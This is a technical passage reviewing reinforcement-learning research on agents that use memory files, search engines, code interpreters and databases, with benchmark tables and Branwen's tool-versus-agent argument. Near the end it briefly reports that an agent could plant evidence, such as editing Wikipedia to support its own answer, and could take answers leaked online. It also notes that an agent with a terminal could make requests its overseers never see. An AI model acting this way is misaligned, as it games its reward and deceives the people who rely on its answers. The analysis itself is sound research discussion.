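An agent receives no reward at the moment it makes a useful write to memory. If a question about Buddy comes 30 sessions later, the agent may have made hundreds of other writes in between, and a single reward at the end reinforces or discourages all of them equally. Zoph and Le's controller had the same problem, because a single reward applied to all the tokens that described an architecture. Memory-R1 keeps the delay short by training on examples that each contain one turn of a conversation, a memory already built from the earlier turns, and the questions linked to that turn.

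*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with longer training runs. GRPO compares attempts as if they started from the same situation, but an agent's earlier writes change the situation for its later ones. Suppose attempt A saved the fact about Buddy in session 1 and attempt B did not. In session 10, A records Scout clumsily and B records him well. Only A can later answer that Andrew has two dogs, so GRPO rewards A's clumsy write and penalises B's good one.

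Memory-R2 adds a second comparison. For some sessions, the program restores the memory saved just before the session and has the agent process that session several times. The repeats all start from the same memory, so a difference in reward must come from how the agent handled the session or from chance. The reward is the quality of the answers to questions about that session, measured by word overlap (F1), minus a penalty if the memory takes up too much space. If three repeats score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation 0.14, so their advantages are about +1.4, −0.7 and −0.7.

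These repeats can only show how useful the memory is right after the session, so they would miss a later update that destroys a good entry. Memory-R2 therefore also compares complete attempts by their final memories, and matches each question to the session that contains the evidence. That matching needs a data set that records where the evidence is, and a deployed agent's ordinary conversations would not include such a record.

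Memory-R2 scored 50.6 on F1 on the LoCoMo benchmark, compared with the published 43.1 for Memory-R1, which used the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The two studies divided the benchmark differently, so the Memory-R2 ablations are better evidence. In these, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time and used a larger, frozen model to answer the questions. "Evidence missing" is the share of the required evidence that never reached the memory.

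| Version of Memory-R2 | F1 | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, without the repeats | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Only the memory manager trained | 45.3 | 16.1% |
| Only the fact extractor trained | 28.3 | 56.5% |
| No curriculum | 24.1 | 46.5% |

The gain in the fairer comparison was three points. The curriculum, which lengthened the training conversations from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32, mattered far more. When the agent trained on 32 sessions from the start, its F1 on validation questions peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, because early mistakes in the memory damaged everything that followed. Zaremba and Sutskever had also needed to start with short inputs.

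In Memory-R2, training the memory model, which writes memories, improved results more than training the answer agent, which reads them. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter answer agent, training the memory model raised F1 from 26.4 to 45.2. Training the answer agent as well raised it to 50.6.

A memory that lasts from one task to the next makes credit harder still. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, left the language model frozen and put a small learned table in charge of its memory. For each kind of situation, such as an agent that keeps repeating the same action, the table estimates the value of retrieving a few entries or many, reusing an old plan, merging entries, deleting some or doing nothing. After a task with *n* memory decisions and a final reward *r*, the program updates the value of decision *j*, counting from zero:

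Q*j* ← Q*j* + α (γ^(*n* − *j* − 1) *r* − Q*j*)

If γ is 0.9 and there are ten decisions, the last decision moves towards the full reward and the first towards only 39% of it. With GPT-4.1-mini, this controller raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points over a memory system with fixed rules, and reduced the amount of text the model had to read by 11–24%.

But the reward covers only the current task. Merging duplicate entries takes effort now and mostly helps later tasks, so it may receive no credit, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The same applies to deleting useless entries, an action that starts with a slightly negative rating in the table.

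### Inputs longer than those in training

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, dealt with delay partly by rewarding each write immediately. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, reads a long text in chunks and maintains a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. Its reward for the writes after chunk *t* is

*r*t = *r*1 + *r*2,t + β *r*3 + γ *r*4,t

where *r*1 is the accuracy of answers at the end, *r*2,t is the share of the agent's commands that ran correctly, *r*3 rewards a short memory and *r*4,t is the share of writes that a larger language model considers valid. The final accuracy counts equally for every chunk, while *r*2,t and *r*4,t depend on the current one. The average score over seven tasks fell from 0.642 to 0.543 without the larger model's judgements. Quadrupling β from 0.05 to 0.2 shortened the memory by two fifths and reduced the score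 to 0.525.

Before RL, the same model with the same memory scored 0.389, and GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, scored 0.517, so a well-organised memory was not enough on its own.

The agent trained on texts of at most 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but could also handle a collection of 474,000 tokens. On nine longer tasks from another benchmark, it averaged 0.592. A system that retrieved the two most relevant chunks of the original text for each question averaged 0.502, and a model that read the text directly averaged 0.461. The comparison with the direct reader is weak because that model's window held only about 32,000 tokens, so it never received most of the text.

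This generalisation is less surprising than it may seem, because the agent always makes the same kind of decision, about one chunk and the memory so far. A longer text mainly means more decisions. The agent also kept much of what it read, and its memory of the longest collection took up 323,000 tokens, about two thirds of the original. It came first on only five of the nine tasks. On LongMemEval, retrieving chunks of the original conversations scored 0.581 against the agent's 0.520, presumably because the agent had discarded details needed to answer the questions.

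### Ordinary files as memory

The agents above manage their memories with special commands. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave theirs a folder and a command line, on the theory that a model trained on program code already knows how to handle files. The study, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, appeared in September 2026. Its method, CAMG-RL, trains one model on four kinds of long task:

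- **Shop:** The agent makes six purchases for a customer. A later request may depend on an earlier one, for example by asking for a curtain in the colour the customer chose for a phone case.
- **Coding:** The agent repairs a fault in a software project, and hidden tests check the repair.
- **DeepResearch:** The agent answers a question by searching a fixed collection of documents.
- **AutoResearch:** The agent builds a machine-learning model from a data set and has to beat a simple baseline.

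When the context window fills up, or after each purchase in Shop, the program instructs the agent to write a continuation file of up to 8,192 bytes. The program then clears the window and gives the agent the file's location but not its contents, so the agent has to open the file. The agent may also create other files at any time.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 12,800 episodes with PPO, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. The rewards come from the tasks, and none is for keeping good notes. Each response, whether it writes a note or buys a curtain, gets the advantage

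A*t* = (*r*t + *r*t+1 + … + *r*T) − V(*h*t)

where V is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come, given the text *h*t in the context window. Later rewards count in full, however long the delay.

In Shop, each of the first five purchases earns 1/7 and the last earns 2/7, and a wrong purchase ends the episode. Suppose the fourth purchase depends on a colour from the first. An agent that noted the colour can earn 1 in total, while one that didn't may choose wrongly and stop at 3/7. If V is 5/7 when the agent decides whether to write the note, writing it and earning 1 gives an advantage of +2/7, and skipping it and stopping at 3/7 gives −2/7. Over many episodes, the agent learns to write the note, although no single episode shows that the note was the reason for the higher reward.

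The table shows success rates on 128 new tasks of each kind. For Shop, the figure is the share of purchases completed.

| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with file memory | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Frozen model with Mem0 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 10.9% | 19.7% |
| AgeMem | 16.7% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 25.3% |
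| CompactionRL | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

CompactionRL and AgeMem trained on the same tasks for the same length of time. CompactionRL learns to summarise its context window when the window fills up, while AgeMem has six special memory commands. Luo and colleagues repeated the training of CAMG-RL and CompactionRL five times. CAMG-RL averaged 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and CompactionRL averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

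### Gains from memory and gains from practice

The rise from 17.4% to 54.4% came from training rather than from having a memory, because the frozen model had the same files. Training taught the agent to use them, but also to shop, fix code and build models. CompactionRL, which had the same practice but no files, gained 31 of the 37 points. The other six points are the advantage of files over learned summaries, which was statistically significant only for Coding and AutoResearch.

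AgeMem hardly used its memory commands, so its results help further separate the effects of practice and memory. It attempted the commands in 53 of 261,941 training responses, and only one attempt worked. Yet it matched CAMG-RL on Coding and made about 70% of CAMG-RL's gain on AutoResearch, so practice can explain most of the improvement on those tasks. In Shop, AgeMem completed 16.7% of purchases, or one in six, as an agent would if it got the first purchase right and then failed the second. Nearly all of the gain in Shop depends on carrying information from one purchase to the next, and a summary does this as well as a file does.

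Luo and colleagues also tested whether the contents of the files mattered. They paused the trained agent just after its context window had been cleared for the first time, emptied its memory files and let it continue. Average success fell by 14.1 points, and success in Shop fell by 29.4 points. Replacing the contents with notes from a different task of the same kind lowered average success by 11.5 points.

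Other experiments changed the method itself:

| Version of CAMG-RL | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54.4% |
| Separate advantage for each token | 50.1% |
| File edits through a special patch command | 48.6% |
| Continuation file only, in training and testing | 41.8% |
| No direct learning from responses that use memory files | 21.1% |

The agent with only a continuation file did worse than CompactionRL, so CAMG-RL's lead depends on the additional files. The last row is harder to interpret because that version also ignored any response that handled memory and task files together, so the agent got less practice at the tasks. An agent that never learns to write a valid continuation file also wastes its limited number of actions on failed attempts.

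Luo and colleagues measured how often the agent used files voluntarily by counting complete chains, in which it stored a fact, retrieved it later and then acted on it. They excluded the compulsory continuation file. Complete chains occurred in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. Most episodes still had none, partly because many tasks fit into a single context window or need only the continuation file.

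AgeMem completed no chains. RL can reinforce only actions that the agent sometimes samples, and the untrained model was less likely to produce AgeMem's commands than ordinary file commands. For storing a fact, the difference was 0.205 nats (a unit of log-probability) per token, which over a 50-token command would make AgeMem's version about 28,000 times less likely. With its original training method, which also rewards good use of memory, AgeMem completed chains in 14.1% of episodes and averaged 38.7% success.

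Good notes could not make up for weak programming. In Coding, 94 of the 128 test episodes lasted long enough for the program to clear the context window. The agent wrote its continuation file and read it back in all 94, but it solved only 12 of these tasks. It solved 22 of the 34 tasks with shorter episodes, which were probably easier.

An agent could sometimes recover from a bad note. In one AutoResearch episode, the agent copied the template for the continuation file without filling it in. After the program cleared the window, the agent found nothing useful in the file, so it inspected its unfinished training script, which served as a memory although the agent had not written it for that purpose. The agent discovered that the script tested the model on its own training data, and fixed the error.

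On SWE-bench Verified, which contains none of the projects from training, CAMG-RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 7.6% to 15.8%. The rate for a 9-billion-parameter version rose from 14.8% to 27.6%, above the 22.0% of a frozen 122-billion-parameter model. These comparisons again don't separate the effect of memory from that of practice at fixing code, and the program cleared the context window less than once per task on average.

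Luo and colleagues deleted the folder containing all of this memory at the end of each episode. An agent that kept the folder could build on earlier tasks, but it would also keep any errors or corrupted entries, and it would need to learn from rewards that arrive several tasks later.

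## Software, databases and the internet as actions

An agent's notes contain only what it has already read or worked out. To get any other information, it has to use outside software, such as a search engine, a database or a program that executes code. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists the use of such resources among the choices that make an agent more intelligent.

### The tool-call loop

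A language model only produces text, so the program around it has to turn some of that text into actions. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes out some reasoning.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query between two special markers.
3. The program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to the search engine.
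4. The program adds the top three passages to the context window, between another pair of markers.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It may search again or write a final answer.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a message that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. Calculators, databases and code interpreters can be used in the same loop, because the program only needs to recognise the call and paste in the result.

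### Learning to search from the final answer

Search-R1 uses the same reward as Memory-R1, which is 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels which queries are good or when the model should search.

Suppose the model is asked in which city a museum's architect was born. In one attempt, it answers from memory and gets it wrong. In another, it pastes the whole question into the search engine, finds pages about the museum and guesses wrong. In the other two, it searches for the architect's name, then for that person's birthplace, and answers correctly. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so GRPO makes every piece of text in the two successful attempts more likely, including both queries and the decision to search.

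This reward does not penalize searching, so training does little to discourage unnecessary searches. Jin and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model searched more often as training went on.

The passages need special treatment, because they are part of the attempt but the model did not write them. The log-probability of a whole attempt is a sum of two parts:

log P(attempt) = Σ log πθ(model's text) + Σ log P(returned text)

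The second part depends on the search engine and not on the model's parameters θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. The correct update therefore leaves it out:

Δθ = α A Σt *I*t ∇θ log πθ(*y*t | earlier text)

Here A is the advantage, and *I*t is 1 if the model wrote token *y*t and 0 if the search engine returned it. PPO and GRPO use a version that also limits the size of each change.

If a 40-token query retrieves 500 tokens of Wikipedia, 93% of the terms in an update without this mask would come from text that the model didn't generate. A correct answer would then train the model to recite the passages, and a wrong one would train it to avoid their wording. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the average score was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

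### What Search-R1 gained

Jin and colleagues trained the model on two sets of questions and tested it on seven. Most questions in three of the test sets require a single fact, while the other four sets require the model to combine several. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows averages of the published results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
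|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| RL without search | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| One automatic search, no RL | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

In the fairest comparison, which kept the RL method and training questions the same, access to the search engine added 15.5 percentage points.

It is less clear how much came from learning to choose searches. RL alone raised the score for direct answers by 9.5 points, and one automatic search raised it by 12.3. If these gains added up, the two together would reach 39.9%. Search-R1 reached 43.1%, but a version that started from a model already trained to follow instructions reached 38.5%, about what addition would predict. Applying RL to a system with one fixed search per question would have shown how much choosing searches contributed, but Jin and colleagues did not test this.

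Multi-step questions give better evidence that letting an agent choose its own searches helps. Search-R1 beat a single automatic search by 16 points on these questions, compared with 8 points on single-fact questions. If a question asks where a building's architect was born, for example, the agent has to learn the architect's name before it can search for the birthplace, so it cannot write both queries in advance.

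Smaller models learned less. With 3 billion parameters, Search-R1 scored 30.3% or 32.5%, depending on the starting model, compared with 27.0% with a single automatic search. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar system from the same month, also used GRPO and gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate.

### The live web

Wikipedia is easy to search because its text is fairly reliable, the copy used in training never changed, and several of these question sets take their questions from it. OpenAI had tried the live web four years earlier. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage and finish. After each command, the program cleared the context and supplied a new summary, which was the model's only record of earlier steps.

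GPT-3 could not use the commands without training, so people first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned from most of these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Nakano and colleagues used its predictions as the reward for ordinary RL and, separately, to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers from the model trained on demonstrations.

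Judges preferred the RL model's answers to the imitating model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 attempts 68% of the time, and adding RL to that method hardly helped. One explanation from Nakano and colleagues is that nobody can tell in advance which websites will be useful. With 64 attempts, the program can visit many more websites and choose after seeing what each attempt found.

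The best version's answers beat those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time and the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. It still relied on some unreliable pages. For example, when someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, its answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

WebGPT needed demonstrations because GPT-3 could not use the browser without them. By 2025, a short written instruction was enough for a model to produce some valid searches, and reinforcement learning could start from those.

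### Code interpreters

Agents can use a search engine to look up facts and a code interpreter to do computation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 10,000 mathematics problems and let it run Python programs as it worked. They tested it on two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems from an olympiad-level collection. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

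| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The text-only model in this comparison appears to be the ordinary Qwen3-8B without the extra RL, so the gains in single attempts combine the effects of Python and training. Training is less likely to explain the results after 256 attempts, because earlier research that Lin and Xu cite found that RL on text alone improves single attempts but often reduces the number of problems a model can solve at least once. On AIME, though, the difference after 256 attempts is only two questions in one year and three in the other.

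Python helped with more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had another language model rate how well a standard algorithm could solve each olympiad problem. Even among the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more than the model without it after 256 attempts.

One problem concerned polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, drawn inside a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asked how many pairs (*m*, *n*) up to 100 are possible. The model first worked out by reasoning that, with *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), such a polygon requires

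*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π

This equation has no simple solution. The model worked out the geometry and wrote a short Python program that checked each of the 10,000 pairs for a change of sign and counted 940.

Lin and Xu also tried to make the agent run code earlier by adding a small bonus for doing so to the reward for correct answers, but training collapsed. If all four attempts at a problem are correct and the bonuses make their rewards 1.10, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.90, GRPO subtracts the mean, 1, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.079. The resulting advantages are about +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3, so the update heavily penalizes two correct answers for running code slightly late.

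The researchers solved this by calculating the advantage from correctness alone and then adjusting it by at most a fixed share of its size, so that a correct answer could never be penalized for its timing. The agent's first program then appeared at about the 1,000th token instead of the 4,000th, and the agent ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem, up from 1.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change measurably, so using tools more does not necessarily make an agent more accurate.

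### A proof that tools enlarge what a model can do

Lin and Xu offer a theoretical reason for such gains. They start from a theorem by Fang Wu and colleagues that RL on text can only redistribute probability among outputs the model could already produce. If the original model gives a solution zero probability, it never samples that solution, so no reward can reinforce it.

In practice, a tiny probability is as bad as zero. Lin and Xu therefore consider the set of attempts *y* at a problem *x* to which a model *p* gives at least some probability ε:

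suppε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

Their first theorem states that, for some ε and some problems, this set is strictly larger for a model with a tool than for the same model without it. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns a random but permanent string of *m* bits to every input. A model that can call the box simply copies its output. A model that cannot call it has to guess, and so

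*p*text(*y* | *x*) = 2^−*m* × *p*tool(*y* | *x*)

If *m* is 20 and the model with the tool succeeds half the time, the model without it succeeds about once in two million attempts. If ε is 1%, the solution is in the first model's set but not the second's.

This example assumes much of what it is meant to prove, since no amount of reasoning can predict a random oracle's output. Real software is different because, for example, the hash function SHA-256, which Lin and Xu mention as the practical counterpart, follows published steps that a model could in principle write out itself.

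Their second theorem deals with this by counting tokens. A program that checks every number up to *n* takes a few dozen tokens, however large *n* is, but a model that reasons in text has to write down each check. At ten tokens per check, ten million numbers would take 100 million tokens. The limit in Lin and Xu's experiments was 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 numbers. For any token limit, some problems are so large that only the model with the interpreter can carry out the procedure.

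### Where the proof and real models differ

The second theorem concerns which procedures a model can carry out, and a model may still reach the same answer by another route. For example, a model without Python cannot add the first ten million whole numbers one by one, but it can find their sum with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Tools are necessary only where no such shortcut exists or the model has not learned it.

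The proof also leaves out the length of the input. Lin and Xu give the example of a program that solves a system of 1,000 equations with a few tokens of code. Such a system has a million coefficients. By Lin and Xu's definition, the prompt counts towards the limit, so if it has to include the coefficients, neither model has room for the problem. The advantage is real only if the coefficients are already in a file or a short rule generates them.

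Both theorems also assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one, because it can choose never to call the tool. A policy that never calls the tool is possible, but a trained model has one particular policy, which may call it often. Suppose a model finds a certain solution by reasoning in 1.2% of its attempts, just above an ε of 1%. If it then learns to call Python in 60% of attempts, the probability of the purely textual solution falls to about 0.5%, which is below ε, so the model can no longer be counted as able to find it. Something like this may have happened in the experiments. Of the 512 olympiad problems, the model with Python solved 15.4% that the text-only model had failed, but it failed 1.8% that the text-only model had solved. Some of those roughly nine losses may also be bad luck, because the success rates are so low.

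Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, databases, external memory and programs that check answers. A model is extremely unlikely to guess the exact text of a web page it has never seen. But answering a question usually requires only one fact from the page. If the model considers eight answers equally likely, it will guess correctly one time in eight, no matter how long the page is. The proof therefore overstates the benefit of search for a model that already knows a lot.

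### Databases

An agent can use a database to answer questions that no web page answers. Suppose a shop keeps two million orders in a table and its owner asks which region had the highest average order in March. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, to select the March orders, average them by region and return the row for the region with the highest average. If the agent has misspelled a column name, the database returns an error message, and the agent can correct the query in the next round of the loop.

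During RL training for this skill, a program can run the agent's query and compare the result with that of a correct query written by a person. This comparison can miss mistakes. If the agent forgets to exclude cancelled orders, the same region may still come first, and the faulty query earns the full reward. Running each query on several versions of the data would expose more of these mistakes.

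Comparing results with and without access to the data means little here, because a model that has never seen the shop's orders can only guess among the regions. Nearly all of its success comes from access, so the gain depends as much on how private the data are as on how well the agent queries them.

SQL also has commands that change or delete rows. An agent with a read-only account can only look up information in the database, but one with full access can also alter the shop's records through the same interface.

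### Agents that build their own tools

People usually decide which tools an agent gets, but an agent with a terminal can write its own. Ren and colleagues treat creating tools as a separate form of self-improvement from choosing or refining existing ones. In their notation, a new tool is added to T, the set of tools in the scaffold.

Take an agent that has a terminal, a folder of 10,000 reports and no search engine. If the reports average 500 tokens, reading them all would take five million tokens. The agent can begin with a standard command that lists every file containing a given word. For a common word, this returns thousands of files, so the agent writes a short program that ranks them. A simple rule gives each word the weight

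log(number of files / number of files that contain the word)

and adds up the weights of the query's words each time they occur in a file. If "turtle" occurs in 10 files and "survey" in 5,000, their weights are 6.9 and 0.7. A file that mentions turtles once then ranks above a file that contains "survey" nine times. The agent saves the program, and from then on it can find the five best files with one command and read about 2,500 tokens.

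This home-made search engine misses files that say "tortoise" and cannot find facts that aren't in the folder. A terminal without a network connection gives an agent more computation and better access to what is on the disk, but no new information about the world.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also made tools when they wrote their own editing commands. RL can teach tool-making only if the tool helps before the agent receives its reward. For a single question, writing a search program may take longer than looking through a few files. A tool becomes more useful as the agent answers more questions with it, so an agent whose folder is deleted after each task has less reason to build one.

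### The same models with and without tools

Developers often test a model twice, once with tools and once without. The table shows results for Claude models in 2026. The Claude Mythos Preview results come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page by hugobowne that summarises Anthropic's tests on an exam of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The others come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Chartography covers charts and BenchCAD covers computer-aided design. The last column shows how much of the error without tools was removed by adding them.

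| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | 92% | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Best earlier Claude model | 49% | 65% | 31% |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 83% | 32% |

Fable 5.2 gained fewer percentage points from tools than earlier models did, but on each test, tools cut its errors by almost the same proportion as the older model's. Two tests are too few to establish a rule, but there is no sign in them that better models stop benefiting from tools. Using a better model can also help more than adding tools. On BenchCAD, Fable 5.2 without tools scored ten points higher than the best earlier model with tools, but on Chartography it scored well below Opus 5.5 with tools.

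Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Mythos Preview scored 5.7 points higher with tools, but this gap does not measure the effect of tools because the two models are different.

Even a comparison within one model can mix several effects. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that call other tools. It could also work through up to three million tokens, with a summary replacing older text every 50,000 tokens. Some of its 7.9-point gain may come from being able to think for longer, and the overall gain does not show whether search or code helped more.

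The scaffold can improve an agent's performance more than any particular tool. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents. Anthropic's internal scaffold raised this to 72.7%, and adding Python tools raised it to 87.6%. Comparing only the lowest and highest scores would make the whole gain seem to come from Python, when most of it came from the scaffold.

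Safety filters also complicate comparisons, because a query that sets off the filter in only one condition would be answered by a different model in each. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, the system passed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam.

An agent on the web may also find the exam's answers there. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 read the transcripts of all attempts, and counted an answer as wrong if the tested model had evidently taken it from such a page. These checks can miss a page that repeats a question without naming the exam. But leaks would have to be very common to explain the whole gain from tools. Mythos Preview got 43.2% of the questions wrong without tools, so if leaks were equally likely for easy and hard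 questions, it would have needed to find the answers to about 18% of the exam.

### Is a chatbot that only searches a tool system?

Like Karnofsky's tool system, a chatbot with a search engine displays an answer, but it first runs a series of searches that nobody approved. Under a strict reading of his definition, it is an agent while it searches. But Karnofsky allowed a tool to take preset, safe actions to collect data, so the classification depends on whether searching is safe.

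Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of harmful side effects from WebGPT to be very low because it could send queries to Bing and follow existing links but could not fill in forms. They pointed out that a model able to use forms could have edited Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. RL would probably have reinforced such an edit if the model had ever happened to try it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent learns to search well without anyone labelling its queries, but it can also be rewarded for using evidence it planted.

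Restricting an agent to searching and clicking links prevents most actions on the outside world, but not all. Its queries send information to the company that runs the search engine, and may include private details from the user's question. Some websites also confirm a registration or cancel a subscription as soon as someone opens a link.

Asking a person to approve each step would make the chatbot a tool in the strict sense, but the person might find it easier to do the research without help. WebGPT could take up to 100 actions per attempt, and its best version made 64 attempts, so a single answer could require 6,400 approvals. A less laborious option is to run one automatic search, chosen by a fixed rule, and then have the model answer. On multi-step questions in the Search-R1 experiments, this method scored 20.0% and the trained agent scored 36.1%, although part of the difference came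 from training.

Search therefore gives agents an advantage over systems that need approval for every action, but not over a tool system in Karnofsky's looser sense, which could run the same searches. Search-R1 is very safe because it reads a stored copy of Wikipedia that it cannot change. With a terminal and an internet connection, the same model could send any request that a program can send, and a person who saw only the final answer would not know which requests it had made.

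## The argument that these capacities widen the gap

An agent that searches well or keeps good notes answers more questions correctly, but this favours agents only if a tool system could not do the same. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. Similarly, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are working on agents because their users want them. The economic argument could hold even if agents were no more intelligent than tool systems.

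The argument about intelligence goes further. Branwen doesn't number its steps, but it needs five premises:

1. An agent can do whatever a tool system can, because it can take no action except answering.
2. Choosing what to compute, store or look up improves answers as well as actions.
3. An AI's own design is one more thing to choose.
4. An AI can learn to make these choices at an acceptable cost.
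5. A tool system cannot get the same gains.

Together, these capacities imply that the best agent is more intelligent than the best tool system. Branwen also expects the gap to grow as computers get faster and tasks get harder.

### Premise 1: an agent can do whatever a tool system can

Branwen offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent that does nothing but communicate is a tool system. The set of policies open to an agent, Πagent, therefore contains every policy open to a tool system, Πtool, and the best policy in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one:

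max V(π) over Πagent ≥ max V(π) over Πtool

Here V(π) measures how good the answers are under policy π. The two sides may be equal, and Branwen acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tool systems are equally intelligent.

The inequality compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. An agent needs data to learn when not to act, such as when not to use a search engine, and a model without a search engine doesn't have to learn this. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from memory but only 78% when it searches first, because some search results mislead it. After *n* attempts of each kind, the measured difference has a standard error of √(0.33/*n*), so the true difference of two percentage points is twice the standard error only when *n* reaches about 3,300.

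The agent also has to gain more from the learning than it loses during practice. If it answers 70% of questions correctly during 10,000 practice questions, when it could have answered 80%, it loses 1,000 correct answers. If it then settles at 82%, it needs another 50,000 questions to make up the loss. A service with millions of users can easily reach that number, but an agent that must learn a new job from a few dozen cases cannot. Branwen states both conditions, enough data and a long enough horizon, right after the proof. A developer can also test the agent with and without search and switch off whatever doesn't help, but then the developer, not the agent, has learned when the agent should not act.

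### Premise 2: choosing what to look at improves answers

In the earlier example of a threshold on a line, binary search needs ten labels where random sampling needs roughly a thousand, because each label in binary search halves the remaining interval and 2^10 = 1,024. An evenly spaced grid also needs about a thousand, so the saving comes from choosing each point after seeing the previous label.

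This example assumes that labels are never wrong, a setting that *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* calls very restrictive and seldom relevant in practice. A single wrong label permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the program can request seven independent labels at each midpoint and follow the majority. It then needs 70 labels and succeeds about 97% of the time, still far better than random sampling. But if labels near the threshold are almost random, for example correct only 51% of the time, a single reliable majority takes more than 16,000 labels.

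The saving can also vanish when the boundary is only slightly more complicated, as Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Suppose the points lie on a circle and a straight line separates the classes. If the line cuts off an arc with 10% of the points, about ten random labels will find the arc and two binary searches will find its ends, which takes around 30 labels in total. If the arc contains only 0.1% of the points, the program has to request on the order of 1,000 labels, whatever its strategy, because no label from the rest of the circle indicates where the arc is.

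If an algorithm uses no randomness, choosing each measurement based on earlier results reduces its worst-case error by at most a factor of two for a large group of problems. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024) state this known theorem in *On the power of adaption and randomization*. It applies when the algorithm estimates an unknown function *f* from *n* linear measurements, such as the values of *f* at *n* points, and *f* belongs to a convex and symmetric set. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, and a symmetric set contains the negative of each of its members.

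To prove this, suppose we run the adaptive algorithm on the zero function. Every measurement returns zero, which fixes the list of *n* measurements it makes. Let *h* be any other function in F for which all the measurements on this list are zero. The algorithm cannot distinguish *h* from −*h*, so its error on one of them is at least the size of *h*.

A non-adaptive algorithm can use the same list for every function and guess any *g* in F that fits the results. Half the difference between *f* and *g* also belongs to F, and all its measurements are zero, so it is one of the functions *h*. The non-adaptive error is twice the size of that *h*, so it is at most twice the worst error of the adaptive algorithm.

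Krieg and Ullrich (2026) give a simple example of such a set in *Approximation of Functions*, the functions on a circle of length 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. If a program measures zero at 500 evenly spaced points, the function can still rise or fall by 0.001 between two neighbouring points. An adaptive program also needs 500 points to guarantee an error of at most 0.001, because measurements that are all zero don't show where to measure next.

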